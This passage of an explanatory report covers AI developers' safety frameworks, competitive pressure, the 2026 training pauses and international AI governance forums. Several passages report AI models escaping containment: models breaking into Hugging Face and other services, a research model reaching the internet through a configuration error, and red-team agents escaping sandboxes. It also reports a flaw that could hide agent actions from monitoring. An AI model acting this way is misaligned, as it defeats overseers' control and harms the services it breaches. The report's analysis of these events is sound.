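Anthropic's promise to delay when ahead follows the logic of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a company with a bigger lead can take more safety precautions. Its promise to match careful rivals is what a company would do in a stag hunt. But suppose that three companies approach this level together, and two of them can show that their systems are safe while the third cannot. Anthropic then has no significant lead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. Because the leading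 developers are so close together, this could easily be the normal situation.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026.

The policy also shows how rivalry can make precautions more expensive. For the policy's most demanding threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models against the strongest plausible attackers that are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. An agreement could therefore spare its members from having to guard against one another, though the most capable attackers might still be hostile states outside it.

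### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

When OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew criticism.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's dangerous system only under certain conditions. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has developed or released the system. It may then lower its safeguards for that type of danger if it announces the change and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. To avoid what it says would be a race to the bottom, OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

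OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise because a rival might act. But the minimum safeguards the clause requires fall with the rival's standards. If a competitor with weak safeguards weakened them further, OpenAI could weaken its own and still be the more careful of the two. The condition on overall risk is therefore the more important limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

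The reasoning behind the clause fits misuse better than loss of control. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so strict safeguards at one company achieve less when a similar model is available elsewhere. With loss of control, the danger is that a model escapes its own developer, so if a careless company's model might escape, a second company that relaxes its precautions adds to the risk.

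### Reports of shorter and narrower testing

In its account of the 2025 revision, The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. The theory predicts this, but a shorter review is not necessarily weaker, because OpenAI's framework relies partly on automated tests, which can check the same things in less time. To show that competition had reduced safety, one would need to know what the company left out and why.

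OpenAI narrowed its testing in one respect. It had required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and the revision made them voluntary, according to Fortune. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that society-wide measures and its rules on political use would deal with it better, a stated reason unrelated to rivals. The change would have saved some work before each release, but that alone is weak evidence of competitive pressure.

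### The pauses and delays of 2026

Several decisions in the second half of 2026 went the other way.

| Company and period | What it slowed or stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Development and release of Astra | Evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra |
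| OpenAI, 11 days to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for doing them well.)

OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra is the best evidence that a written commitment can affect a company's conduct during a close race. OpenAI made the decision because its Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards for a model at the Critical level while it is still in development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. But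 OpenAI was less prepared than it had intended. It had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, yet it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

The two-week pause had a wider scope and followed real damage. In the July incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not give a sum. It estimates that the company's new monitoring system needed about 20% as much computing power as the running models it monitored, a comparison that leaves out the company's other uses of computing power. If the system reports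 a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, including smaller training runs, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold beyond the two weeks. OpenAI later confirmed that the pause "did not halt all research". The company has also taken smaller steps of this kind. It says it suspended internal access to a model that had disproved a geometry conjecture, because the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed. It restored access after writing new tests and strengthening the safeguards.

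The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. The pause therefore produced some new safety work, though it may not have been enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired those affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according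 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026).

Anthropic's delay is the only one in the table that did not follow a specific incident or an alarming test result. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights (the trained parameters that a thief could copy) before it began pretraining, and wrote that the company acted "proactively" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. Events probably still influenced the decision, since Amodei also cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason to slow down.

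Anthropic chose this delay even though its revised policy would not clearly have required it. Companies that weaken a written promise therefore do not always act less cautiously. Still, rivals can plan around an unconditional promise in advance, which they cannot do with a voluntary delay.

### What rivals did in the meantime

OpenAI announced its August pause a few days after Anthropic said its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then, both companies were giving some new models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, but neither was stopping.

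Developers kept releasing models after Amodei's call on 12 September to pace the frontier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, during OpenAI's training pause. Google released its four Gemini 4 models in October and November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while it was delaying its next pretraining run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, objects that the company released the products it can sell now on schedule, while delaying a training run that nobody outside can see.

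The objection fairly describes who bore the burden and when. But a model released in September may have finished its main training much earlier, so these releases do not show that anyone sped up because a rival had paused. Delaying pretraining affects products that would have reached customers later, so the effect of Anthropic's delay on its competitive position would not yet have been visible by early December.

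The release dates also don't show whether OpenAI lost ground. Two weeks is short compared with the usual gaps between American developers, and the company kept working on other things. The largest competitive loss either company has claimed is from an earlier case, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He was defending his company's record, so the estimate is not neutral.

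These cases suggest that competition limits caution without removing it. Developers accepted pauses of days or weeks when they had a clear reason, and kept selling their existing models. The cases can't show how long the pauses would have been without rivals. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to check that its own models are aligned.

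### Anthropic's stock market listing

A public listing could add to the pressure, because shareholders may object to spending money on delay. In August, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei publicised the training delay.

Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already told investors about a recent decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month" in its prospectus, filed on 26 October. The prospectus listed the decision among the risks to the business, alongside a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so this is some evidence that the delay was real. It also shows that Anthropic thought the risk of falling behind competitors was serious enough to disclose.

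Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 9% on the day of the essay. The rise is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the stock whatever they thought of the essay, and investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay. A few days of trading also cannot show how shareholders would react to a much longer delay.

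### Simulated races

Real decisions are few and each happens only once, so researchers have also studied how people behave in simulated ones. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies as the technology advances. In 2024 the team described patterns from 43 games that facilitators ran over four years. Races between the players were destabilising. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

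Exercises like this can reveal ways for an agreement to fail that a two-company model leaves out, such as theft of a rival's work. They cannot show how often such failures would happen. The designers decide how fast the technology advances and how dangerous haste is, and players who lose have no employees or investors to answer to. The conclusions also rest on what facilitators noticed, and no one compared games that differed in only one rule.

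Fernández Domingos and Han ran a more controlled test. Its clearest finding was that players became less careful after an opponent had been careless, which resembles Anthropic's stated fear about its rivals. But the players chose alone and for small stakes, whereas a company's decision passes through executives, safety staff, lawyers and a board.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's main reply is that competition can also spread good practice. In passages thezvi quotes from the November essay, Amodei says Anthropic has hired many people who were attracted by some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies "become much more interested". He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

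The mechanism is plausible, since researchers are scarce and some care deeply about safety. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Freedman argued that more of its researchers would have left without the August pause. Still, thezvi points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much these matter to recruits.

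Some safety practices did spread. In its 2026 assessment, Anthropic noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own. Some companies have also added programs called classifiers, similar to Anthropic's, that detect and block requests related to biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

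The order of events fits Amodei's account, but it does not prove that Anthropic caused the change. All the large developers faced questions about the same dangers, and some might have written such frameworks without Anthropic's example. Anthropic is also assessing its own strategy, though it is frank about where that strategy failed.

The practices that spread were those a company could adopt while continuing to build more capable models. Anthropic wrote that it had implemented its safeguards against less sophisticated users of chemical and biological weapons at "reasonable costs". Its original commitment to pause could have made it lose the race, and it abandoned that commitment before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been most burdensome. The company had also hoped that its capability thresholds would persuade rivals and governments to act together when a model reached them.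 This mostly did not happen, because it was often unclear whether a model had reached one. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguard also lets it keep building, since the promise covers only measures of similar or lower cost and does not require a delay.

A further objection, from thezvi, is that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to count, and that building more powerful models gives its rivals a reason to hurry. If the practices that spread are too weak, the harm from the added speed could outweigh their benefit. He argues that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The two claims are hard to compare because nobody can observe how fast the other developers would have moved without Anthropic.

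Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon matched the promise, which is how a race to the top should work. By the end of November, thezvi wrote, both companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, because the companies also had intellectual property to protect.

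## Calls for an international discussion and the forums that hold it

A company that admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, cannot require its rivals or a foreign government to do the same. Since at least 2017, people who work on AI have called for measures that reach beyond a single company. They first asked rival developers to cooperate, and by 2025 many were asking governments to prohibit some kinds of development. Governments have mostly responded by holding meetings. By early December 2026, no international meeting had produced a binding limit on a frontier developer, but some had changed what companies document and publish.

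### The calls, 2017 to 2026

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that works on dangerous technologies, gathered researchers and company leaders at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI. Under the principle on races, development teams should cooperate actively so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both signed. The principle does not define corner-cutting or explain how a team would find out that a rival was doing it, and the signatories set up no body to follow it up.

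The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes long-term technologies, held a meeting in San Francisco in June 2019 on how developers could cooperate in practice. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, reports the discussions among about fifty people, including some from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. An earlier meeting had recommended starting with concrete, low-stakes matters to set a precedent for later cooperation. One session applied this to China, proposing that Chinese and foreign developers work together on accidents, misuse, racing and the wide distribution of benefits, through partnerships between laboratories, industry groups and communities of experts. Developers could perhaps keep talking while their governments were in dispute, because researchers everywhere share some professional norms.

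The main objection recorded at the same session was that even a well-meant technical exchange may help another country's military. Participants also noted that no mechanism for such cooperation existed. The participant list includes nobody from a Chinese AI company. One hopeful sign was that the Chinese company Baidu had joined the Partnership on AI, an industry group founded by American firms, but Baidu left in 2020.

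Two appeals in 2023 showed how much the wording of a request affects who will sign it. In March the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that they did not stop and that current systems are far more powerful. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hassabis all signed this one, which required nothing specific of their companies. Britain announced the first international AI safety summit about a week later, though its officials had probably started planning before the statement appeared.

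Scientists who did not speak for their governments went into more detail. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings mainly between Chinese and Western scientists, began in Britain in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, were among the conveners. The participants asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five things that no AI system should do:

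- copy or improve itself without human approval
- seek power
- help to build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks
- deceive its makers

Later that year, in Venice, the scientists asked states to prepare for AI emergencies together and to fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for limits that states could verify. These statements show that eminent scientists in rival countries can agree on fairly specific limits. They are weaker evidence of what governments would accept, since the participants already took the danger seriously.

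The Global Call for AI Red Lines brought the same idea to the UN General Assembly in September 2025. AI Red Lines lists the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley as the organisers. Signatories included Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. They asked governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers did not endorse a particular list of red lines, according to CoinGeek, but their examples included letting AI launch nuclear weapons and releasing uncontrolled hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached such an agreement.

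A month after that call, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely, CBS News reported. Neither condition comes with a test, so supporters and opponents could argue for years about whether both had been met. The signatories include Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to CyberScoop. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were not among the original signatories.

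In July 2026, staff of several competing American developers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that such agreement was striking in an industry full of bitter rivalries. Within seven weeks, Amodei published an essay with almost the same title.

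The pause letter of March 2023 asked for more than the staff letter of 2026, but the later authors had a better idea of what a limit would need, such as a defined threshold and a way to check compliance. The more a call would have required developers to give up, the fewer of their leaders signed it. This fits the theory that each company prefers mutual restraint but does not want to restrain itself first. The staff letter avoided part of this problem by asking for the means to slow down later.

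### The forums compared

| Forum | Who takes part | Main output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, from 2023 | Governments, companies and experts invited by the host | Declarations and company promises | None |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, with advisers named by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU | Reviews of the evidence | None |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies of nine countries and the EU at its launch | Joint tests and methods | None |
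| UN scientific panel | 40 scientists serving in a personal capacity | Assessments and short briefs | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and other groups | A summary by the co-chairs | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement | The agreement itself | No known limits on developers |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Briefings on AI | Can bind all members, but five states have a veto |

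### The summits and the bodies they created

The first summit met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments and companies also agreed that firms should not be solely responsible for testing powerful models. The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* reports that Sunak, then prime minister, defended the lack of legal force by saying that laws take time and that governments first had to know what they were legislating for. He thought binding rules would probably be necessary eventually.

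Before the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of leading researchers complained that governments were moving far too slowly. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, according to the University of Oxford (2024). Companies made their most specific promises of the series at the Seoul summit.

The Paris summit of February 2025 had a broader agenda. Countries including France, China and India signed its declaration, which called for a global dialogue and warned against concentrating the market in a few firms. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a report in the Greek newspaper Ελεύθερος Τύπος. He also warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. India held the next summit in New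 Delhi in February 2026.

The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the independent experts had full discretion over its content. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the organisers published the second edition just before the New Delhi summit to inform the discussions there.

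The network of safety institutes began in November 2024. Its members can develop common tests without first agreeing on common laws, which matters because American policy on AI regulation has changed with each administration. China did not join, so the network cannot give American and Chinese officials a shared assessment of a model.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue with one resolution in August 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which has two American and two Chinese members. In its preliminary report, the panel (2026) wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. It also described an evidence dilemma, in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late.

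The panel's mandate lets it describe evidence but not prescribe policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its work. In September the panel nevertheless offered practical advice in a brief on the Hugging Face incident. The members did not predict a serious loss of control, but they wrote that the traditional approach to security was failing. They suggested layers of protection like those in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on agents' tools, records of agents' activity and a way to cut agents off, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*.

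The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations also took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

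One of the co-chairs, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had hoped the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", as the UN agency ITU reported. He probably meant the 1945 conference at which countries signed the UN Charter. The result was much more modest. The co-chairs' summary, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* condenses, found four areas of growing agreement:

- AI has great promise but wide-ranging effects, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
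- Differences in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the summary's four points would require a frontier developer to do anything differently. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines, including bans on social scoring and on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four points contain no such bans.

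The consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, help explain why. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain, and a body that works by agreement among governments will tend to reflect what most of them want.

The dialogue's future is also uncertain. It will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN describes it as a yearly event, but its current mandate covers only one more session, according to participants in a policy discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues. The panel's mandate lasts three years.

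### China's proposed organisation

China has been building a separate institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a Pacific summit later that year. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its provisional headquarters are also in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop their own AI and close an "intelligence gap".

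Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe were doubtful about the organisation. They said that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than by diplomacy. Several feared that the organisation and Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, would divide discussion of AI governance into two camps, neither of which would include both of the countries whose developers matter most.

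### Leaders' appeals in late 2026

In June 2026, Altman told the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, that they needed an "international forum" to set accepted testing standards and analyze risks impartially. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that a dispute over access to American models overshadowed the discussion. The American government had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, which President Emmanuel Macron of France called a "strictly nationalist" reaction. The ban gave America's allies reason to worry about access when they were meant to be discussing safety.

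On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing and give independent evaluators enough access, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest proposal was a new institution under the UN that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement was not binding and did not specify those thresholds.

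The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). It therefore lacked the signatures of the governments with direct authority over most frontier developers. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' requests in *Statement* but said the situation urgently required practical solutions.

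Two days later Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, which had first met on the risks of AI in 2023. Amodei suggested starting with "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control. Altman said that AI laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and recalled that rival countries had cooperated on powerful technologies before, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

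Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, disagreed about the main danger, even though his company had been the victim in July. He thought it was the unequal distribution of powerful AI, which could favour attackers over defenders and give a handful of companies and countries power over the rest. He recommended open models and better disclosure of incidents, and warned against basing decisions on frightening stories.

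*AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms. The UN Security Council could in principle order every state to act, but the United States and China can each veto such an order. That same week, the two governments were discussing a line for reporting AI incidents to each other, which they could set up without any other state's consent.

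On 9 November, Macron convened a smaller and more mixed group of about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and online. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the call, according to *KI-Risiken* from the Swiss news site cash.ch. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, took part and signed a common text. Developers agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and evaluators would publish non-sensitive results in a public directory. Macron wrote that he had "secured commitments from everyone", in a post quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

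Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a wider agreement. He told the UN in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" among the members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good.

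Burnham based his warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its staff believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain", according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

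The compact may move more slowly than Burnham wants. bdnews24's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he said waiting for the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 would be too slow. Yet according to a Politico analysis relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Britain will probably avoid a major move when it takes over the G20 presidency in December and instead begin private talks aimed at that summit. The analysis adds that Burnham needs the consent of the United States, China and the industry. One official suggested a coalition of willing countries. Such a group would be easier to assemble but might leave out the countries whose restraint matters most.

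### How a forum without legal power can affect developers

In the stag hunt described earlier, a company gets 8 if both companies take care, 6 if it is careless while its rival takes care, 3 if both are careless, and 0 if it alone takes care. The company takes care if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 0.6. A meeting can change the payoffs or the company's estimate of that chance, but it cannot force either company to be careful.

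If a trusted scientific report convinces a company that carelessness on both sides is more dangerous than it thought, the company needs less trust in its rival before it will take care itself. This works better if rivals accept the same report, which is a good reason to include scientists from both China and the United States.

Two rival companies may each be worried in private but doubt that the other is. Hearing the other express concern can directly reduce that doubt. Once both have spoken in the same room, each knows that the other is worried and that the other knows of its own worry. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Duettmann and colleagues listed ideas for creating it as a next step for cooperation with China.

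A public promise makes carelessness more expensive. Suppose both companies promise to take care and that breaking the promise costs a company 2 in lost trust, whatever the rival does. Exploiting a careful rival is now worth 4, and mutual carelessness is worth 1. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, taking care pays when

8p > 4p + 1(1 − p)

or when p is above 0.2. The penalty matters less if the prize for cheating is large. If exploiting a careful rival was worth 10 to begin with, a penalty of 2 would not make the company careful at any level of trust below certainty. A penalty of 2.5 would do so at any level above one half.

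Promises alone may carry little information, though. Even a company that intends to be careless has a reason to make the same promise as a sincere one, because its payoff is 6 instead of 3 if its rival is careful. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about stag hunts in 1990. During the Bletchley summit, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, posted a cartoon in which the delegates declare AI a potential catastrophe and add that they cannot wait to develop it first. Outsiders learn more from a promise if they can see whether the company has kept it.

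### Who kept the Seoul commitments

The company commitments from Seoul are a good test because they included a visible task and a deadline. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. In it, the company had to explain when a model's severe risks would become intolerable and how it would keep them below that point. If precautions could not do so, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

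By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve, or their parent companies, had signed. METR's count did not include eight other signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. By that count, about a month after the deadline, three fifths of the signatories had published a policy, which was the easiest part of what they had agreed to do.

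Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there cannot explain those frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit, which strongly suggests that the summit deadline affected them. But xAI met the deadline only with a draft that applied to unspecified future models. It promised a final version within three months and took about six.

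A developer may also publish a framework without following it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The promise gave critics a standard to cite, as public promises should, but the only penalty was some bad publicity.

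The Seoul promise not to develop an intolerably dangerous model has held up worst. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional version in February 2026 because rivals might continue even if it stopped, and OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards in some cases if a rival has already released a dangerous system. Neither company has clearly broken the promise, because each decides for itself which risks are intolerable and the signatories never created a body that could rule on the question.

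The Seoul commitments seem to have made several large companies write safety policies sooner than they otherwise would have. There is much less evidence that the commitments changed any decision about whether to build a model. The text that companies signed at Macron's meeting in November 2026 covers more of what matters, including independent evaluation, but it has no timetable, so nobody will be able to say when a company is late.

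### From safety to investment

Critics complain that the summits drifted from their original subject, and the names support them. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Macron used the Paris meeting to promote €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Amodei called that summit a "missed opportunity" because it had paid too little attention to the speed of progress and the risks. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, saying in part that it did not deal adequately with national security.

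Organisers of the later summits could reply that governments always had more than safety to discuss. A meeting about jobs, public services and access attracts many countries that would have little to do at a technical meeting on loss of control. The scientific work also continued alongside the wider agenda. After the Hugging Face incident, the leaders' appeals of September and November 2026 were again about testing, incident reports and human control. Fear of a particular event may therefore influence the agenda more than what the host calls the summit.

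Still, the drift meant that the summits after Seoul did not set the companies another task with a deadline, although that part of the process had most visibly worked.

### The voice of poorer countries

The UN panel found that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot build or inspect, and that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to examine a frontier model. Decisions made at a small summit or inside a company may affect these countries even though they had no part in making them. Chatham House, a British policy institute, has called for wider representation by geography, culture and economic status. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by an organisation of developing countries, asks for money and measurable progress to back up earlier promises.

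The UN process was partly an answer to this complaint. The panel's members come from all five UN regions, and more than one participant in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global AI governance. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also call it a rare opportunity when other routes to cooperation are closing. Kenya and South Africa supported the September call, whose signatories said that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

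However, a larger forum does not necessarily give its members more influence over frontier developers. Others in the same discussion thought the Geneva meeting was abstract and doubted the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. Poorer countries can refuse to endorse an agreement that ignores them, and they can offer or withhold markets, data and sites for data centres. But they cannot slow a training run in California or Hangzhou, and the two governments that could do so prefer to discuss their most sensitive concerns with each other.

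## Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, and by late 2026 the two presidents were raising the subject in person. The talks have produced a joint position on nuclear weapons and a plan for each government to warn the other of dangerous AI incidents. Neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

### From Geneva to Washington

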